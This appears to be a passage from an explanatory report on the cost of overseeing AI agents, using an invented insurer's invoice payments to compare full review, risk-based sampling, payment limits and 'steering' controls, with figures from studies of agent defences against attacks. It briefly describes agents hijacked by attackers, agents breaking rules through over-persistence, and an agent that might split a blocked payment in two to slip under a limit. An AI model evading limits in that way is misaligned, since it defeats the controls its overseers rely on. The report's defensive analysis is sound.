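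Randomised experiments would give clearer answers, but they have become hard to run. An early-2025 trial by METR found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. In a newer experiment, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once (METR, 2026). METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now, but considers its new data too unreliable to say how much.

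Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys, which measure how many firms use agents rather than what they gain. McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The survey ran online and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

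### How human review becomes the bottleneck

An agent can't speed up a process beyond the pace the next stage can handle. At the hypothetical insurer, even a two-minute check of each payment would keep 20 clerks busy throughout the run.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, some changes took longer to get through review and others got no human review. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from first human review to final acceptance. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

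Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and there was no sign that AI-written changes led to extra bug fixes. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or many human reviews may never have caught much. But reversal and bug-fix rates can miss security weaknesses, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so they are weak evidence for cutting the review of payments.

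Other organisations may be moving the same way, though the evidence is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

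Demirer and colleagues use a formula to describe how a bottleneck limits output. At each stage, people add their own effort, *H*, to the work that arrives from the stage before, *W*. Both equal 1 before the firm adopts AI. With the values that best fit the data on autocomplete, the stage's output is:

output = (0.75 × *W*⁻³ + 0.25 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If incoming work doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 43%. An unlimited supply of incoming work would raise it by no more than 59%. Several such stages in a row would remove most of the original gain. The model's exponents come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

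Newer agents can already open pull requests themselves, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottleneck in some of the later stages. But before automating a slow review stage, a firm should find out how many mistakes that stage catches.

### Choosing which payments to review

Suppose one in 1,000 of the insurer's payments is wrong, and the insurer never gets the money back. On average, the insurer then makes 1.2 wrong payments a day and loses £1,800 a day. A clerk costs £30 an hour and spends two minutes on each invoice, half the time that earlier examples allowed for a thorough check.

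Reviewing all 1,200 invoices takes 40 hours and costs £1,200. If the clerks catch 80% of the errors, the review saves £1,440, leaving the insurer with a net gain of £240 a day.

Now suppose software picks out the riskiest 5%, or 60 invoices, and these account for 60% of the expected loss. Reviewing them takes two hours and costs £60. With so few to look at, the clerk catches 90% of the errors among them and saves £972 (£1,800 × 60% × 90%). The insurer gains £912 a day, nearly four times as much. Reviewing the other 1,140 invoices would cost another £1,140 and save only another £468.

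The figures are invented, but fairly large changes to them wouldn't alter the ranking. If each check took four minutes, full review would lose £960 a day and the smaller review would still gain £852. Full review would also lose money if the clerks caught fewer than two-thirds of the errors, which is likely given how people performed in the approval studies described earlier. Full review would become the better choice if errors were more than about twice as common, affecting more than one payment in 410.

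### Why rare large losses decide the matter

The calculation so far leaves out disasters. Suppose that once in 1,000 days an intruder changes the bank details of nearly all the insurer's suppliers, except those whose invoices the software usually picks out. The insurer would lose nearly all of the run's £1.8 million, which adds £1,800 to the expected daily loss. If only full review can catch this, and has the same 80% chance of doing so, it saves a further £1,440 a day. Its net gain rises to £1,680 a day, while the smaller review's stays at £912.

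Full review is now the better choice if such a disaster happens more often than about once in 2,100 days, or roughly every six years. An insurer that has used agents for two years can't estimate that rate from its own records. Even if one happens once in 1,000 days on average, there is a 69% chance of a full year without a disaster, and managers may conclude that they wasted £1,200 a day on clerks. An average also counts one loss of £1.8 million the same as 1,000 losses of £1,800, although a single large loss could do far more damage to a small firm.

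A hard limit would make the decision depend much less on that guess. The payment system could send no more than £50,000 a day in total to accounts whose details had changed in the past week, unless a clerk had confirmed the change by phoning the supplier. The intruder could then take at most £50,000, which would cut the expected loss from £1,800 a day to £50. The limit would also hold back nearly the whole payment run on the first day, so staff would soon notice. If the phone calls took an hour a day, the limit would cost £30 a day.

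| Policy | Daily cost | Net gain from ordinary errors | Net gain including the rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,200 invoices | £1,200 | £240 | £1,680 |
| Review the riskiest 60 | £60 | £912 | £912 |
| Review the riskiest 60 and limit payments to changed accounts | £90 | £882 | £2,632 |

The assumption that only full review could catch the disaster is also hard to satisfy. Because the insurer already limits each payment to £5,000, a loss of £1.8 million would take at least 360 wrong payments. If a clerk checked 20 random invoices before the run and had an 80% chance of recognising each wrong one, the chance of finding at least one would be more than 99%. Those checks would cost £20. Full review makes more sense for the few actions that need approval anyway, such as permanently deleting customer records.

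### What each control slows down

The hourly cost of clerks is only part of the cost of oversight, since some controls also delay the agent's work.

| Control | What it slows | Staff time it takes | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Only work outside the limits | Setting them, and handling exceptions | Tasks whose needs are hard to predict |
| Sampling | Nothing, if the agent doesn't wait for the result | A fixed amount each day | Rare errors that each do great harm |
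| Approval | Every action that has to wait | Grows with the number of actions | Fast, repetitive work |
| A hold before payment | Every payment, by the same amount | Very little until an alert | Urgent work |
| Steering | Only the action that breaks a rule | Writing and testing the rules | Tasks with no permitted alternative |

Steering means blocking an action and telling the agent what it may do instead. In the earlier example, 36 of the insurer's daily invoices exceed £5,000. Stopping the run for four minutes while a clerk dealt with each one would more than double the run's length. With steering, the payment system would tell the agent to put the invoice in the clerk's queue and move on to the next one. The clerk would still spend the same time on the 36, but the other 1,164 payments would not have to wait. The message should name the permitted alternative, because an agent told only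 that £5,400 is too much might try two payments of £2,700.

According to the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point, which sells security software, says a firm should immediately stop an agent that an attacker has taken over. But Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to break a rule because it pursues its task too persistently, and it would rather steer that agent than shut it down. It also warns that users will find ways around controls that interrupt them too readily. In Check Point's own laboratory test, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did with no control. The test was a research experiment and did not evaluate a commercial product.

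Some academic tests have found similar results. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which data an agent uses in each action and checks it against written rules. An insurer could, for example, write a rule that stops an agent from making a payment with bank details taken from an email. When an action breaks a rule, the system suggests a safe way to continue. On one benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and agents finished more tasks than without any defence. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents finished fewer legitimate tasks when a run ended every time software detected an attack, but that giving the agent feedback improved both safety and task completion. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checks before each action barely changed the task completion rate, which stayed between 70% and 71%.

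A control that is too strict can still prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks, even if it explains its refusals. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), strict rules with feedback cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% across six kinds of work, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%. In finance, success on legitimate tasks fell to zero. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two controls. One interrupted 2.6% of legitimate runs, and 91.7% of all the runs it interrupted still ended safely. The stricter one interrupted 24.7% of legitimate runs, and 64.6% of all the runs it interrupted ended safely. The insurer should therefore test any steering product on a few hundred ordinary invoices as well as on attacks, and count how many of those invoices the agent fails to pay.

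### Whether oversight cancels the gain

Firms often adopt agents to avoid waiting for people. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion article that argues for stronger controls, acknowledges that organisations use agents "specifically to remove the human bottleneck". If people check everything an agent does, much of the saving disappears. Paying all 1,200 invoices by hand would take 80 hours and cost the insurer £2,400. Reviewing every invoice for two minutes would cost half that, and a thorough four-minute check of each would cost the full £2,400.

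The study by He and colleagues supports part of this argument, since a company that wanted more output ended up with less human review. But the study doesn't show whether the company would have earned more or less if it had kept its old standard of review, or that all oversight is too expensive. Reviewing the riskiest 60 invoices costs the insurer only 2.5% of what it would spend on paying invoices by hand.

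The opposite view, held mostly by people who sell controls for agents, is that firms will give agents more work once they trust those controls. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) quotes JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, saying that only 17% of organisations run AI at production scale because the rest lack trust and control. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports a similar claim by George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, that Anthropic's business customers had pushed for CrowdStrike's technology before they deployed Anthropic's products.

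Neither claim comes with a study of firms before and after they added controls. The McKinsey survey doesn't settle the question either, because large companies, which have expanded their use of agents faster and can probably afford better controls, also have larger budgets and more technical staff. A control may also be less useful than it seems. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, accepts Kurtz's comparison with brakes that let a driver go faster, but says that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it", so a company still has to work out when an agent should be stopped.

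The idea is still plausible because a cheap control can pay for itself even if it leads managers to delegate only a little more work. The insurer's smaller review and limit on changed accounts together cost £90 a day. Even if they never prevented a loss, they would cover that cost if they gave managers the confidence to delegate one more task that saved a clerk three hours a day. The benefit would be smaller if the new task needed its own review.

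The insurer could test both views on its own work. For a month before adding a control and a month after, it could record how many invoices it paid correctly, how many staff hours they took, including reviews and repairs, and what other work it gave its agents. A month is enough to measure delays and staff time, but not to show whether the control prevents a loss that happens once in 1,000 days.
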